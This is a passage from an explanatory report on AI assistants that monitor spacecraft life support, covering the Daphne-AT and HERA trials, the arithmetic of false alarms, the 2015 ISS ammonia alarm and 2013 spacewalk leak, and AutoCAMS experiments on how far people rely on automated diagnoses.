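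This is an expert opinion about future use, and Frank reports no times or error rates to support it. The controllers were qualified to judge whether the displays made sense, but they know Orion's systems far better than an astronaut would, so they could spot an implausible diagnosis that a crew might accept. Their approval is therefore better evidence for using ACAWS in mission control than on a ship near Mars. The project, first reported in 2015, later moved the software to flight-type computers, which tested the software but not its users.

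### How Daphne-AT works

Researchers have studied Daphne-AT in more experiments than any other assistant described so far. Daniel Selva and his colleagues at Texas A&M University, including the former astronaut Bonnie Dunbar, developed it with NASA funding. They began work in 2018 and built it mainly to study how people work with such software.

Daphne-AT monitors a live stream of life-support data, such as the concentrations of oxygen, carbon dioxide and trace contaminants. According to Texas A&M Engineering, it alerts the crew when a value leaves its normal range. An ordinary alarm does this too, but Daphne-AT then suggests what caused the abnormal values and which procedure to follow.

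The assistant uses a knowledge graph with several hundred items and links, which its developers took largely from procedures for HERA, NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog. Selva, Josan and colleagues write in *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* that the graph covers the habitat's life-support components, the anomalies they can have and the procedures that resolve them. Each known anomaly has a signature, the pattern of readings it usually produces. For example, high carbon dioxide, low oxygen and high humidity can indicate a failure of the unit that removes carbon dioxide.

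Daphne-AT compares the abnormal readings with these signatures and lists the causes that could explain them. In later studies, it also gave each cause a likelihood score so that the crew could see which was most probable. As a simple illustration, suppose the score is the number of matching readings. If carbon dioxide and humidity are high but oxygen is normal, the removal unit's signature matches two of the three readings. The removal unit then ranks above a fault whose signature matches only one, although the normal oxygen reading is a reason to doubt that the removal unit is the cause.

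The crew can also type questions. Daphne-AT originally recognised only questions that matched its developers' templates, but it now uses a language model. It still looks up most of its answers in the graph, which Selva says helps to control invented answers.

### The 12-person laboratory study

Selva's team first compared working with and without Daphne-AT in a laboratory at Texas A&M, and published the study in the *Journal of Aerospace Information Systems* in 2025. The 12 participants were graduate students with backgrounds in science or engineering and an average age of about 25. Their knowledge of aerospace engineering and experience of flying varied.

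In *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, Josan, Dutta and colleagues describe two sessions for each participant, one with the assistant and one without. In each session, the participant tried to resolve five life-support anomalies under time pressure, such as a failure of the carbon dioxide removal unit. NASA software generated the anomalies, and participants made the repairs in a virtual 3D copy of HERA. Surveys after each session measured workload and situational awareness (how well someone understands what is going on).

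| Average result | With Daphne-AT | Without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies resolved, out of five | 4.1 ± 0.3 | 2.7 ± 0.4 | 0.002 |
| Mental workload | 45.5 ± 6.7 | 66.0 ± 4.8 | 0.002 |
| Situational awareness | 5.2 ± 0.6 | 4.4 ± 0.7 | 0.052 |

The ± values are standard errors, which indicate how much an average might vary from one group of participants to another. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect. An anomaly counted as resolved only if participants correctly identified, diagnosed and fixed it.

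The participants resolved 82 per cent of the anomalies with Daphne-AT and 54 per cent without it, and they worked faster with it. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain because only 12 people took part. If Josan and colleagues used an ordinary paired t-test, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.6 to 2.2 anomalies out of five.

Mental workload fell by almost a third. The journal article reports no significant change in the overall score for situational awareness, though the result only just missed the usual threshold of 0.05. Two parts of the score did improve, the demand on people's attention and their understanding of the situation. Selva and colleagues had been too optimistic when they earlier told a NASA research meeting that all results so far, including those for awareness, showed significant improvements.

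More than 70 per cent of the participants (at least nine of the 12) considered Daphne-AT reliable and trustworthy, with good reason, because it almost always gave the right answer. In a podcast interview, This Week in Space's *More AI in Space* (2025), Selva says his team did not vary the assistant's accuracy in these first experiments, so the study measures how much correct advice helps. A less accurate assistant could help less, or even make people perform worse than they would without one if they followed its mistakes.

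The participants' inexperience could also have made the assistant look more useful. When they worked without Daphne-AT, they had a manual of about ten pages explaining the equipment, its typical anomalies and their remedies. A student under time pressure may struggle to find the right page, but a trained astronaut might already know what to look for.

### Forty-five days in HERA

A second study tested Daphne-AT in HERA itself, a mock habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center where crews of four live for 45 days at a time. The participants were older and more experienced professionals, including engineers, pilots and nurses.

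The first of these missions ran from October to December 2021. Selva and colleagues had each crew member work alone on six anomalies, three with Daphne-AT and three without. The four then worked together on six harder ones, using the assistant for three. Josan (2024) reports four missions with 16 people over a year in *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*. If every mission followed the first one's plan, there would have been 96 individual attempts but only 24 group ones.

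Texas A&M Engineering instead reports eight crews of four. Selva mentions two studies at HERA in the podcast, so the higher figure may include crews from both.

In HERA, Daphne-AT made no significant difference to how long people took to resolve anomalies, and Selva says his team did not see the clear benefit it had found in the laboratory. A study of this size could easily miss a small effect, but it would have been less likely to miss an improvement as large as the one in the laboratory.

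Selva offers several possible reasons. The HERA crews had more experience and training, and they had weeks to get used to the habitat and the assistant, while participants in the laboratory had about two hours. The crews also had a better alternative to Daphne-AT. Instead of the ten-page manual, they used a one-page emergency chart, like those space-station crews have, that lists each anomaly with its signature and procedure.

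That chart contains much the same information as Daphne-AT's knowledge graph. A trained person who sees high carbon dioxide and low oxygen can look up the procedure on it, perhaps faster than with software. The laboratory study may therefore have partly measured how slow the manual was. Any future trial should compare an assistant with the best simple aid a crew could have, because a chart costs almost nothing and keeps working when the computers fail.

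Selva suspects that assistants are most useful for complex or unknown anomalies, for which a chart has no entry. This is plausible, but neither study is strong evidence for it. Daphne-AT diagnoses anomalies using the signatures of known ones, so it could also fail to diagnose an unknown one. The team added harder cases, including simultaneous failures and failures that spread from one system to another. The harder anomalies in the group sessions are the obvious place to look for a benefit, but the published summaries don't mention one there.

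HERA was also more realistic than the laboratory, which exposed practical problems. The crew could not speak to Daphne-AT as planned. Speech recognition got much worse inside the habitat, probably because of echoes, and crew members holding equipment needed a hands-free way to start a conversation. Dutta, Josan and colleagues report in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* that they dropped the language interface for these missions.

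HERA could not reproduce danger. Selva points out that his team was not allowed to raise the carbon dioxide or lower the oxygen, so everyone knew the emergency was not real. Frightened people might rely on an assistant more, or lack the patience to use it at all.

### How much people trusted Daphne-AT

The HERA crews seem to have trusted Daphne-AT about as much as the students did, though it helped them less. Josan measured trust with the same questionnaire in both studies. The average score was 30.67 (standard error 2.83) among the 12 laboratory participants. In HERA, it was 25.95 (3.03) after individual sessions and 30.60 (3.14) after group sessions.

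Chance could easily explain the 4.7-point gap between the laboratory and the individual HERA sessions, because the gap has a standard error of about 4.1. Selva likewise says the team found no significant difference in trust between the two groups of participants. Trust was higher in HERA's group sessions than in its individual ones, but the group sessions came later and had harder anomalies, so working as a group may not have been the reason.

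Trust varied more between individuals than between groups. According to This Week in Space, it began at different levels but tended to grow quickly as people used the assistant. A couple of commercial pilots were more reluctant to rely on it, and Selva thinks they felt responsible and wanted to keep control. At least one of them was also the mission commander. This observation covers very few people, but pilots and commanders are the most likely to be in charge during a real emergency.

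### Whether explanations help

Later experiments looked at whether Daphne-AT should explain its diagnoses. In the 2022 conference paper *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues had participants work with the assistant in one session with explanations and in another without them.

Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) followed with a fuller study of 30 people, *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*. They divided participants into three groups, whose assistant had high, medium or low accuracy. Each person again had one session with explanations and one without. Participants performed better with explanations and had higher trust, situational awareness and confidence in their answers.

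The assistant's accuracy affected performance, workload and confidence, but had no significant effect on trust. This seems to conflict with Selva's account of later studies, in which trust rose and fell as Daphne-AT got answers right or wrong. Both could be true, because a person's trust may drop after an error and recover by the time of a survey. The groups were also small, with ten people each if the team divided them evenly, so a real difference in trust could have gone unnoticed. If explanations make people trust the assistant more regardless of its accuracy, they could also make wrong advice more persuasive.

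The latest study, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), examined what happens when Daphne-AT's diagnosis is uncertain. It compared basic explanations, which described each cause's likelihood in words, with advanced ones, which gave numbers and detailed reasons. Participants did markedly worse when the diagnosis was uncertain. The advanced explanations were especially helpful in those cases, perhaps because people could see how close the leading causes were in likelihood.

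An explanation can show the crew that two causes are equally likely, but the crew needs new evidence to choose between them. The version of Daphne-AT in the first laboratory and HERA studies could not accept observations from the crew. In *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment*, Dutta and colleagues describe plans for a version that could. If the readings fitted both a clogged filter and a bad sensor, it would prompt an astronaut to look at the filter and then update its diagnosis.

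## Why would an assistant miss a real fault or raise a false alarm?

Sensor readings fluctuate even when equipment is healthy, so engineers have to decide how far a reading can stray before the assistant warns the crew. A low threshold causes many false alarms, but raising it makes the assistant detect real faults later or miss some.

Suppose a temperature normally varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and a fault raises it by half a degree an hour. A threshold 2 °C above the expected value would typically give a warning after four hours, and a threshold 3 °C above it after six. If the readings follow a bell curve and each hourly reading is independent of the last, a healthy system would cross the lower threshold about 200 times a year and the higher one about 12 times. The lower threshold therefore gives two more hours of warning but nearly 190 more false alarms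 a year. That might be worthwhile if the time to effect is seven hours, because the crew would have three hours to act instead of one. If the time to effect is a week, the two extra hours would not justify the additional false alarms.

The space station's alarm for a rapid loss of air involves a similar compromise. Tobias and McMillan (2023) explain in *Evolution of Hardware and Philosophy of Emergency Response Actions* that the alarm sounds for a fast leak only when the pressure is falling faster than a set rate and has dropped by a set amount. Requiring both should keep a brief fluctuation from setting off the alarm, but also delay it slightly in a real leak. For slower leaks, the alarm sounds only when the pressure falls below a fixed limit.

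### How many warnings would be real?

The rarity of serious faults makes false alarms a bigger problem than they first appear. As an illustration, assume that:

- the assistant checks the whole spacecraft once an hour, or 8,760 times a year
- serious anomalies occur 1.7 times a year, the station's average rate
- each anomaly occupies exactly one check
- the assistant detects 95 per cent of them.

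Only the rate of 1.7 anomalies a year comes from flight experience. The assistant would detect about 1.62 of them (1.7 × 0.95). With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per check, it would also raise about 8.76 false alarms a year. The positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are real, would be 1.62 / (1.62 + 8.76), or about 16 per cent.

| False-alarm rate per check | Real warnings a year | False alarms a year | Positive predictive value |
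|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 1.6 | 8.8 | 16% |
| 1% | 1.6 | 88 | 1.8% |

In the middle row, the assistant judges healthy equipment correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, yet about five out of six warnings are false because healthy hours outnumber anomalies by more than 5,000 to one. Even if the assistant caught every anomaly, the positive predictive value (the share of warnings that are correct) would still be only about 16 per cent.

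The share of warnings that are real depends on how often things break. At the station's early rate of three to four incidents a year, it would be between 25 and 30 per cent. An anomaly that lasts several hours would also give the assistant more than one chance to notice it.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent for a whole spacecraft, or about nine false alarms a year with hourly checks, is hard to achieve. If each hourly check consisted of 100 independent tests, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, about 9.5 per cent of checks would produce at least one false alarm, which is more than 800 checks a year. To keep that number to nine, each test could give a false alarm only about once in 100,000 runs.

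Whether nine false alarms a year is too many depends on what the crew has to do about them. Checking each one for ten minutes would take an hour and a half a year, but having to abandon half the spacecraft for a day each time would be intolerable, even before the crew starts to doubt the alarm.

### What a second source adds

Suppose the assistant checks a second source before it raises a full alarm, and that source confirms 95 per cent of real anomalies and 1 per cent of false alarms. If the first test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, false alarms fall from nearly nine a year to about one every 11 years, and the positive predictive value rises from 16 to 95 per cent.

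Requiring an anomaly to show up in both places also lowers overall detection to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent, so the assistant misses roughly twice as many real anomalies. One compromise is to show the crew the first sign quietly and save the loud alarm for confirmed cases or faults too urgent to wait for confirmation.

These figures assume that the two sources go wrong independently. Suppose both depend on one computer, and its errors cause one in ten of the original false alarms. Those false alarms always pass the second test, because the same errors corrupt the confirming evidence. About one false alarm a year now gets through, 11 times as many as before, and the positive predictive value drops to 62 per cent. A third reading from the same computer would not help.

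Evidence from outside the telemetry system avoids this problem. After the explosion on Apollo 13, controllers first tried to work out whether the instruments were faulty, according to Wu and colleagues. But a faulty data computer could not have produced the loud bang the crew heard or the gas they saw venting into space a few minutes later.

A test can also provide independent evidence. On Apollo 15, a light indicated that the main engine was receiving a command to fire, though nobody had sent one. An engineer suspected that a loose piece of wire had caused a short circuit in a switch. The crew ran a test burn, which gave mission control enough confidence in that explanation to continue the mission.

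### The ammonia alarm of January 2015

On 14 January 2015, an alarm on the ISS warned of a toxic atmosphere. The event shows how one faulty computer can produce a convincing false alarm, although no AI assistant was involved.

The American part of the station uses water to carry heat away from equipment inside, and ammonia, which is poisonous, to carry it to the radiators outside. Heat passes from the water to the ammonia in heat exchangers. If one broke, ammonia could enter the water and then the cabin air.

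Harding (2015), in *ISS returning to normal following false ammonia leak alert*, describes the signs engineers would expect from an ammonia leak. In a fast leak, the accumulator, a reservoir in the water loop, would quickly fill to 100 per cent. The loop would then rupture and the cabin pressure would suddenly rise. In a slow leak, the accumulator would fill gradually, and the air might contain no measurable ammonia for up to a day.

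That morning, the accumulator's reported level jumped by 15 percentage points to 55 per cent and the loop's reported pressure rose by about 5 kilopascals, which set off the alarm. Two seconds later, three circuit cards in the computer that relayed the loop's data failed their self-tests, and controllers could no longer see the accumulator level. The level and pressure readings both appear to have come through this computer, so their agreement was not independent evidence of a leak.

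Software on the station immediately turned off the fans and closed the vents between modules, according to NASA's *New Book Offers Inside Look at Station Flight Controllers*. The crew put on masks, moved to the Russian segment, which has no ammonia, and closed the hatch. They found no ammonia there, but this was weak evidence about the air on the other side of the hatch.

At first the cabin pressure did not rise, so controllers briefly let the astronauts back into the American segment. When it did rise, controllers sent the crew back to the Russian side. CBS News' *Computer glitch briefly triggers fears of ISS ammonia leak* (2015) calls the rise a more convincing sign of a leak. "It looked like a no-kidding pressure increase", said Mike Suffredini, NASA's manager for the station.

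The response to the alarm had probably caused the pressure rise. Harding attributes it mainly to the ventilation shutdown, and says that switching off equipment and using the breathing masks may have contributed. If those steps raise the pressure whether or not ammonia is leaking, nobody can use the rise to tell a real leak from a false alarm.

Controllers considered other explanations early on. A NASA spokesman told SpaceNews that a leak, a faulty sensor or a faulty data relay box could have produced the rise in water pressure, which made the three an ambiguity group. collectSPACE reported that mission control had told the crew by 6 a.m. Houston time that it might be a false alarm. The crew did not return until about 2 p.m.

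During those eight hours, engineers compared the data with the expected signs of a leak and agreed that it did not fit a large one. Controllers restarted the water loop, then switched the suspect computer off and on again. This restored the missing data, which showed a normal accumulator level. According to NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015), the astronauts then went back in wearing masks, tested the air as a precaution and found no ammonia.

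One instrument could have tested the air in the American segment while the crew was away, but it was unplugged in the Japanese module, and the crew could not reach it from behind the closed hatch.

A monitoring assistant could have shortened the search. If its model recorded which computer carried each reading, it could have linked the alarm to the failed cards within seconds. It could also have pointed out that the accumulator had stopped far short of 100 per cent. A model of the ventilation system might have predicted the rise in cabin pressure.

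But the assistant could not have declared the air safe, because no working instrument was measuring ammonia in the empty modules. A computer fault also does not rule out a leak, since both can happen at once. Isolating the crew was right given what anyone knew in the first few minutes.

In *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage*, Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher (2026) imagine the same alarm on the way to Mars. Their assistant first asks the crew whether they noticed irritation, haze or droplets before leaving the module. If they noticed none, a leak becomes less likely, but the isolation stays in place. A flying robot then carries an ammonia sensor to the heat exchanger. Even if the sensor detects no ammonia there, the crew needs a separate measurement of the cabin air before going back.

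The proposal addresses the main gap in 2015, the lack of a way to measure the air without exposing anyone. So far, the team has demonstrated it only with synthetic telemetry, a wheeled robot and a simulated ammonia reading. Lopez-Francos and colleagues say this demonstration shows that the parts work together, but not that diagnosis improves.

A crew on a small spacecraft would also have fewer places to retreat to. Tobias and McMillan note that Orion has about 2 per cent of the station's volume and no section that the crew can seal off. Its crew couldn't wait behind a hatch for ten hours while somebody investigated.

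### The spacewalk leak of July 2013

Eighteen months before the ammonia alarm, NASA made the opposite mistake and explained away a real fault. On 9 July 2013, astronaut Luca Parmitano came in from a spacewalk with between half a litre and a litre of water in his helmet. NASA's mishap board reconstructed what followed in its report, *International Space Station (ISS) EVA Suit Water Intrusion* (2013).

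The crew reasonably blamed Parmitano's drink bag for the water in his helmet. His partner had seen no water there when they were face to face at the airlock, so it must have entered while the airlock was filling with air. Parmitano had been leaning forward then, and could have squeezed the bag with his chest and opened its valve with his chin. Mission control accepted this explanation and told the crew to use a new bag. NASA's *ISS EVA 23 Lessons Learned* records that nobody investigated other possible failures, and the next spacewalk went ahead a week later.

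In fact, debris had blocked small holes in the part of the suit that separates water from the circulating air, so water was spilling into the ventilation system and from there into the helmet.

On 16 July, the carbon dioxide sensor in Parmitano's suit failed 38 minutes into the spacewalk. Six minutes later, he felt water on the back of his head. He told controllers twice, without being asked, that he doubted it came from the drink bag. They ended the spacewalk about 23 minutes after his first report. By the time he reached the airlock, water had covered his eyes, nose and ears, and he had felt his way back along his safety tether. The helmet contained between 1 and 1.5 litres of water.

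The drink-bag theory had also made the danger look smaller than it was. The bag held about a litre, and Parmitano drank what was left in it, so a leak from it should have stopped by itself. The suit's water supply could have leaked more than four litres.

The mishap board found several reasons why nobody had questioned the theory:

- People who worked on spacewalks believed that drink bags leaked, though the board could not find out why. Universe Today quotes its conclusion that this belief "is false".
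- Controllers expected a formal investigation to take up time they needed to prepare for the next spacewalk.
- Small amounts of water had appeared in helmets before without causing serious harm, so the teams had come to regard them as normal.

The failed sensor was another clue. Moisture had disabled these sensors on earlier spacewalks, and the team treated this failure as routine. But the earlier failures had almost always come near the end of a long spacewalk. An assistant with access to the records could have pointed out that 38 minutes was unusually early, and that water in the ventilation system would explain both the failed sensor and the wet helmet.

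It could also have suggested a simple test after the first spacewalk. The day after the second one, the crew filled the drink bag and pressed on it, and found no leak. If they had done this a week earlier, the drink-bag theory would have looked much weaker.

The amount of water needed to refill the suit was another clue. After the second spacewalk, the suit took 1.75 litres, which matched the water in the helmet plus normal use. The same comparison might have helped after the first spacewalk, though normal water use over six hours could have hidden a loss of half a litre.

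The assistant would still have lacked important information. The suit's data included no direct measurement of water in the helmet, so the software would have depended on someone entering what Parmitano felt. NASA's hazard report for the suit did not identify the danger, and no flight rule covered a large amount of water in the helmet. The checklist had a step for "excessive water", but its only instruction was to contact mission control. An assistant that cited this step accurately would not have helped a crew near Mars, who could not get an immediate reply.

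An assistant that searched past reports could even have reinforced the mistake, because after the first spacewalk it would have found a drink bag listed as the cause. The record would need to label that cause as an untested assumption to prevent this.

### Other causes of a miss

An assistant cannot detect a fault that affects none of its sensors. Parisi and colleagues list poorly placed sensors among the difficulties crews face early in an unexpected failure. A temperature sensor at one end of a pipe, for example, may give a normal reading while equipment at the other end overheats.

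Readings may also arrive too rarely to reveal a fault. Parmitano's suit sent its engineering data to the ground once every two minutes, because designers had added that data to a system built to transmit heart readings. To save bandwidth, satellites often send only some of their readings to Earth, and Goetze and colleagues warn that this can hide subtle anomalies. An assistant on board could use the full data, if the sensors record it often enough.

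After the leak, the crew used a vacuum cleaner to dry the suit. While the station was out of contact with the ground, the suit's backup oxygen tank lost nearly 500 pounds per square inch of pressure, and a controller noticed only afterwards. The crew's gauge was accurate only to within 490 pounds per square inch, so almost the whole loss could have fallen within its margin of error.

That loss came from an interaction nobody had foreseen. Suction from the vacuum cleaner had partly opened the tank's regulator, even though the suit's oxygen control was off. Pure oxygen flowed towards an electrical appliance, which could have started a fire. Nothing was broken, so an assistant with correct models of the suit and the vacuum cleaner could still have missed the danger unless someone had modelled the two together. In the earlier cooling-loop example, by contrast, engineers had left an ordinary leak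 out of the model.

An assistant can also miss slow changes, like the worn bearing that monthly retraining could hide. Suppose a small ammonia leak raises the accumulator level by one percentage point a day. A test for a ten-point jump in an hour would never detect it, but a comparison with a fixed starting level would show a ten-point rise after ten days. Engineers would have to allow for temperature, because water expands as it warms and this also raises the level.

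An assistant can miss a real fault because the crew has turned off the test that would detect it. If the crew suppresses a pump's flow test during maintenance and nobody turns it back on, the assistant will miss a later pump failure. Software could reduce this risk by giving every suppressed test an end time and reminding the crew when that time comes.

A correct warning may also fail to reach anyone. Tobias and McMillan point out that in some parts of the station, the crew may be too far from a speaker to hear an alarm. Crew members have to keep track of who might be in those places and warn them in person.

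### When silence is not reassuring

If an assistant gives no warning, the crew can't tell from the silence alone whether the spacecraft is healthy or the assistant has stopped working.

A heartbeat signal helps distinguish them. The assistant sends a short message at regular intervals, say every ten seconds, and a separate device sounds an alarm if several messages in a row fail to arrive. That device needs its own power supply and should not run on the assistant's computer, because one failure could otherwise stop both.

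A heartbeat shows only that the part of the program sending it is running. The part that diagnoses faults may have frozen or may keep reading the same old data. Each heartbeat could therefore include the time of the newest reading and the number of checks completed since the last heartbeat. The assistant could also regularly feed a recorded fault, clearly marked as a test, through the whole system and confirm that a warning appears.

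Even a working assistant may be unable to monitor part of the spacecraft. A coverage display would list the faults the assistant can currently detect, the tests that lack usable data and the tests that someone has suppressed. Before the 2015 alarm, such a display could have shown that no instrument was monitoring the American segment for ammonia, and someone could have plugged one in. The display could not list faults that engineers had never thought of.

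The display also needs to distinguish a clean result from a missing one. In the design by Lopez-Francos and colleagues, the assistant records whether a measurement detected no ammonia, an attempt to measure it failed, or there is no evidence. The crew should see a different message when a robot gets stuck on the way to the heat exchanger than when it arrives and finds clean air.

These precautions matter most if the same fault can damage both the spacecraft and the assistant. On a 30-month trip to Mars with 1.7 serious anomalies a year, an assistant that detects 95 per cent of them has about a 19 per cent chance of missing at least one. If one in ten anomalies also disables the assistant, perhaps by cutting its power, that chance rises to about 46 per cent. A heartbeat alarm would alert the crew to look for the original fault, though it would not identify it.

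They would also need to know how to manage without the assistant. NASA trains station crews to respond to emergencies without onboard computers, Tobias and McMillan explain. If the cabin is losing air, the crew uses a manual pressure gauge, a watch and printed charts to work out how long they have before the pressure reaches 490 millimetres of mercury. The formula is:

*time left = P / (dP/dt) × ln(490 / P)*

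Here *P* is the current pressure and *dP/dt* is its rate of change, which is negative during a leak. If the pressure is 760 millimetres of mercury and falling by 2 a minute, the crew has about 167 minutes. The station's computers make the same calculation, so if the two answers differ greatly, the crew would know that one of them is wrong.

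## When do people rely on its advice too much or too little?

Crews over-rely on a monitoring assistant when they accept its advice, or the absence of an alert, without the checking that the risk calls for. When a valve sticks, for example, they may replace a pump because the assistant wrongly reported a pump fault, or they may not look at the readings because no alert sounded. Crews under-rely on the assistant when they dismiss a correct warning. Even if it correctly identifies the stuck valve, they may treat the warning as another false alarm.

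Some of the most detailed evidence on over-reliance comes from AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology used it in a series of experiments with engineering students. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes the simulation, which keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. A master alarm then comes on, and an automated aid names the fault. The operator orders a repair and controls the affected system by hand for the minute the repair takes. The operator must also log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

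Operators can check the aid's diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stays hidden until they click on it and disappears after ten seconds. This is less convenient than a real control panel, but it let the researchers record which readings each person looked at.

### Following a wrong diagnosis

The first experiment in the 2012 paper had 56 participants in four groups of 14. One group never had the aid. For the second group, the aid gave only a diagnosis. For the third, it also listed what to do, and for the fourth, it carried out the whole response once the participant approved. After a training day, participants worked through five 40-minute blocks. Everyone diagnosed faults by hand in the first and last blocks, and three groups had the aid in the middle three. The experimenters told these groups that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them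 to check each diagnosis.

The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly. Participants who used it got almost all of these right, compared with about 91 per cent for the group without it. The aid also reduced its users' workload. Most users checked its diagnoses, opening 93.5 per cent of the readings they needed to confirm each one.

When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 of its 42 users (43 per cent) followed it. Of the 14 people working without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so most of those who followed the wrong advice would probably have found the right answer on their own.

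Even so, accepting everything the aid said was a good strategy on average. Someone who did so would have got 18 of 19 faults right, or 95 per cent, slightly better than the group without the aid. This may partly explain why people drift into over-reliance. But a high average does not protect a crew if the one wrong repair uses up the time available before a serious fault takes effect.

The three versions of the aid misled similar numbers of people (six, seven and five out of 14), too few people to rank the versions. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which the type of advice did matter. Pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft made more correct decisions when an aid identified the icing correctly. When the aid was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid, even though they could feel how the aircraft was behaving. Wrong advice did more harm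 when the aid also recommended what to do.

### Looking without seeing

Seven of the 18 people who followed the wrong AutoCAMS diagnosis had skipped at least one necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis. People who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual, as if they were checking only out of routine.

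A second experiment examined this with 88 new participants, using only the version of the aid that carried out the response. The simulation stopped as soon as a participant accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and the experimenters asked what the readings had shown. Eleven people had followed the aid, six of them without checking everything. Of the five who had checked everything, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it was much lower. Only one of the 11 had understood that the readings contradicted the aid, and he gave no clear reason for following it anyway.

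*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) had already reported this experiment at a conference, so the two papers are not independent evidence for the effect. Four people is also a very small number. But the finding matters for spacecraft display design, because a record that an astronaut opened the right screen or ticked a box does not prove that the astronaut checked the diagnosis.

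### When no alert comes

The aid in those experiments never missed a fault. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested what happens when an aid does miss faults. They trained 24 students, later excluding one for not following instructions, and told them all that the aid could fail. The aid then missed two of the ten training faults for half the students, and the experimenters made sure those students knew. It caught all ten for the rest.

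In the main session, the aid detected nine faults in a row and then missed the tenth. Of the participants who had not experienced a miss before, 80 per cent failed to notice the problem before the simulated cabin reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced misses in training. The group trained with misses had been opening about 19 readings a minute during quiet periods, compared with 14 in the other group.

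When the aid missed another fault a little later, the gap had almost disappeared, with 22 and 18 per cent failing to notice. The less experienced group seems to have learned to keep watching after a single missed fault. Astronauts should experience such a miss in training, because the first one on a real mission could be fatal.

A crew could not realistically check every few seconds on a long flight. These students watched one small system for 100 minutes, while a crew has to sleep, eat and do other work for months. The crew would need short, regular checks of the most important readings, often enough that a check happens before the faults that worry engineers most can take effect.

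### Ignoring a correct alert

None of these AutoCAMS experiments was designed to test false alarms, so they provide little evidence about when people ignore an assistant that is right. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), the classic paper on this problem, identifies false alarms as a common reason people neglect automation. It traces many of them to designers who set alarm thresholds without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. If five out of six warnings are false, a crew that learns from experience to doubt them is being reasonable.

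Ignoring warnings can still be dangerous. Suppose an assistant detects 95 per cent of serious faults, but the crew ignores one in five of its correct warnings. The crew then responds to only 76 per cent of serious faults (0.95 × 0.8), leaving nearly a quarter unanswered. If engineers lower the warning threshold to detect a few more faults, the crew may stop believing some warnings and respond to fewer faults overall.

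False alarms may not affect every kind of reliance in the same way. Bahner and colleagues distinguish acting on a warning from feeling safe when there is none, and note that researchers still disagree about whether the two are independent. A crew might dismiss alerts from an oversensitive assistant but still feel safe when it is quiet, because they assume such a sensitive alarm would catch anything serious. Doubt about an alert can be useful if it makes people check, but it is harmful if they dismiss the alert without looking.

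### Workload, time pressure and a good record

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on over-reliance and concluded that people monitor automation poorly when they have several tasks at once and manual work competes for their attention. Both experts and beginners do this, and simple practice does not prevent it. Wrong advice also misleads experts, and it misleads teams as well as individuals. A second astronaut therefore will not necessarily catch a mistake, particularly if both are looking at the same diagnosis.

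Relying too much on the assistant is a bigger concern for a crew than for mission control's specialists, because four astronauts have to watch every system between other jobs. A heavy workload could also lead them to ignore a correct alert if checking it means leaving something that seems more urgent.

In *Aircraft automation and human performance*, a study based on 496 incidents reported to NASA's aviation safety database, Hörhager (2025) writes that pilots mostly value automation, but that it can increase mental workload and reduce situational awareness in critical situations. Hörhager also warns that people may trust complex systems too much when they don't understand them. Incident reports are useful for finding such problems, but they can't show how often the problems occur because they leave out flights where nothing went wrong.

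Time pressure is harder to assess because the AutoCAMS experiments did not isolate its effect. In the first 2012 experiment, participants whose aid carried out the response took 21 seconds on average to approve a correct diagnosis, compared with about 28 seconds in the other aided groups. All these groups saw the same diagnoses, so the participants whose aid carried out the response were apparently quicker to accept them. On the most complicated faults, they often skipped a step needed for a proper check, which was to operate part of the system and see how it responded.

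An older AutoCAMS experiment by Lorenz and colleagues had the opposite result. Its most automated aid acted by itself unless the operator stopped it within a fixed period, and people using it spent more time checking. They could not finish sooner by agreeing quickly. Manzey and colleagues caution that differences in time pressure and practice make this experiment hard to interpret. But it does suggest that when a fault leaves hours to spare, the assistant could keep its approval button inactive for a minute or two while the crew looks at the evidence. When a fault leaves only minutes, the crew may have to accept more risk of a wrong diagnosis.

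A good record seems to make people less careful, though the evidence is mixed. In the second 2012 experiment, trust rose as the aid kept diagnosing faults correctly. But six of the 22 people who had seen five correct diagnoses followed the wrong one, compared with three of the 22 who had seen 20. The researchers had expected the opposite, and the difference could easily be chance. A few hours in a laboratory may also be too short to show the effect, because people could trust an assistant much more after it has been right for a year than after it has been right 20 times in an afternoon.

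### Showing trainees that the aid can fail

The best-supported remedy for relying too much on the aid is to let people see it fail. In the second 2012 experiment, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the main session for half of the 88 participants. When it gave everyone a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 people followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail.

| Experiment | Earlier failures of the aid | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
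|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | Missed faults only | 74% of 23 people |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | None | 43% of 42 |
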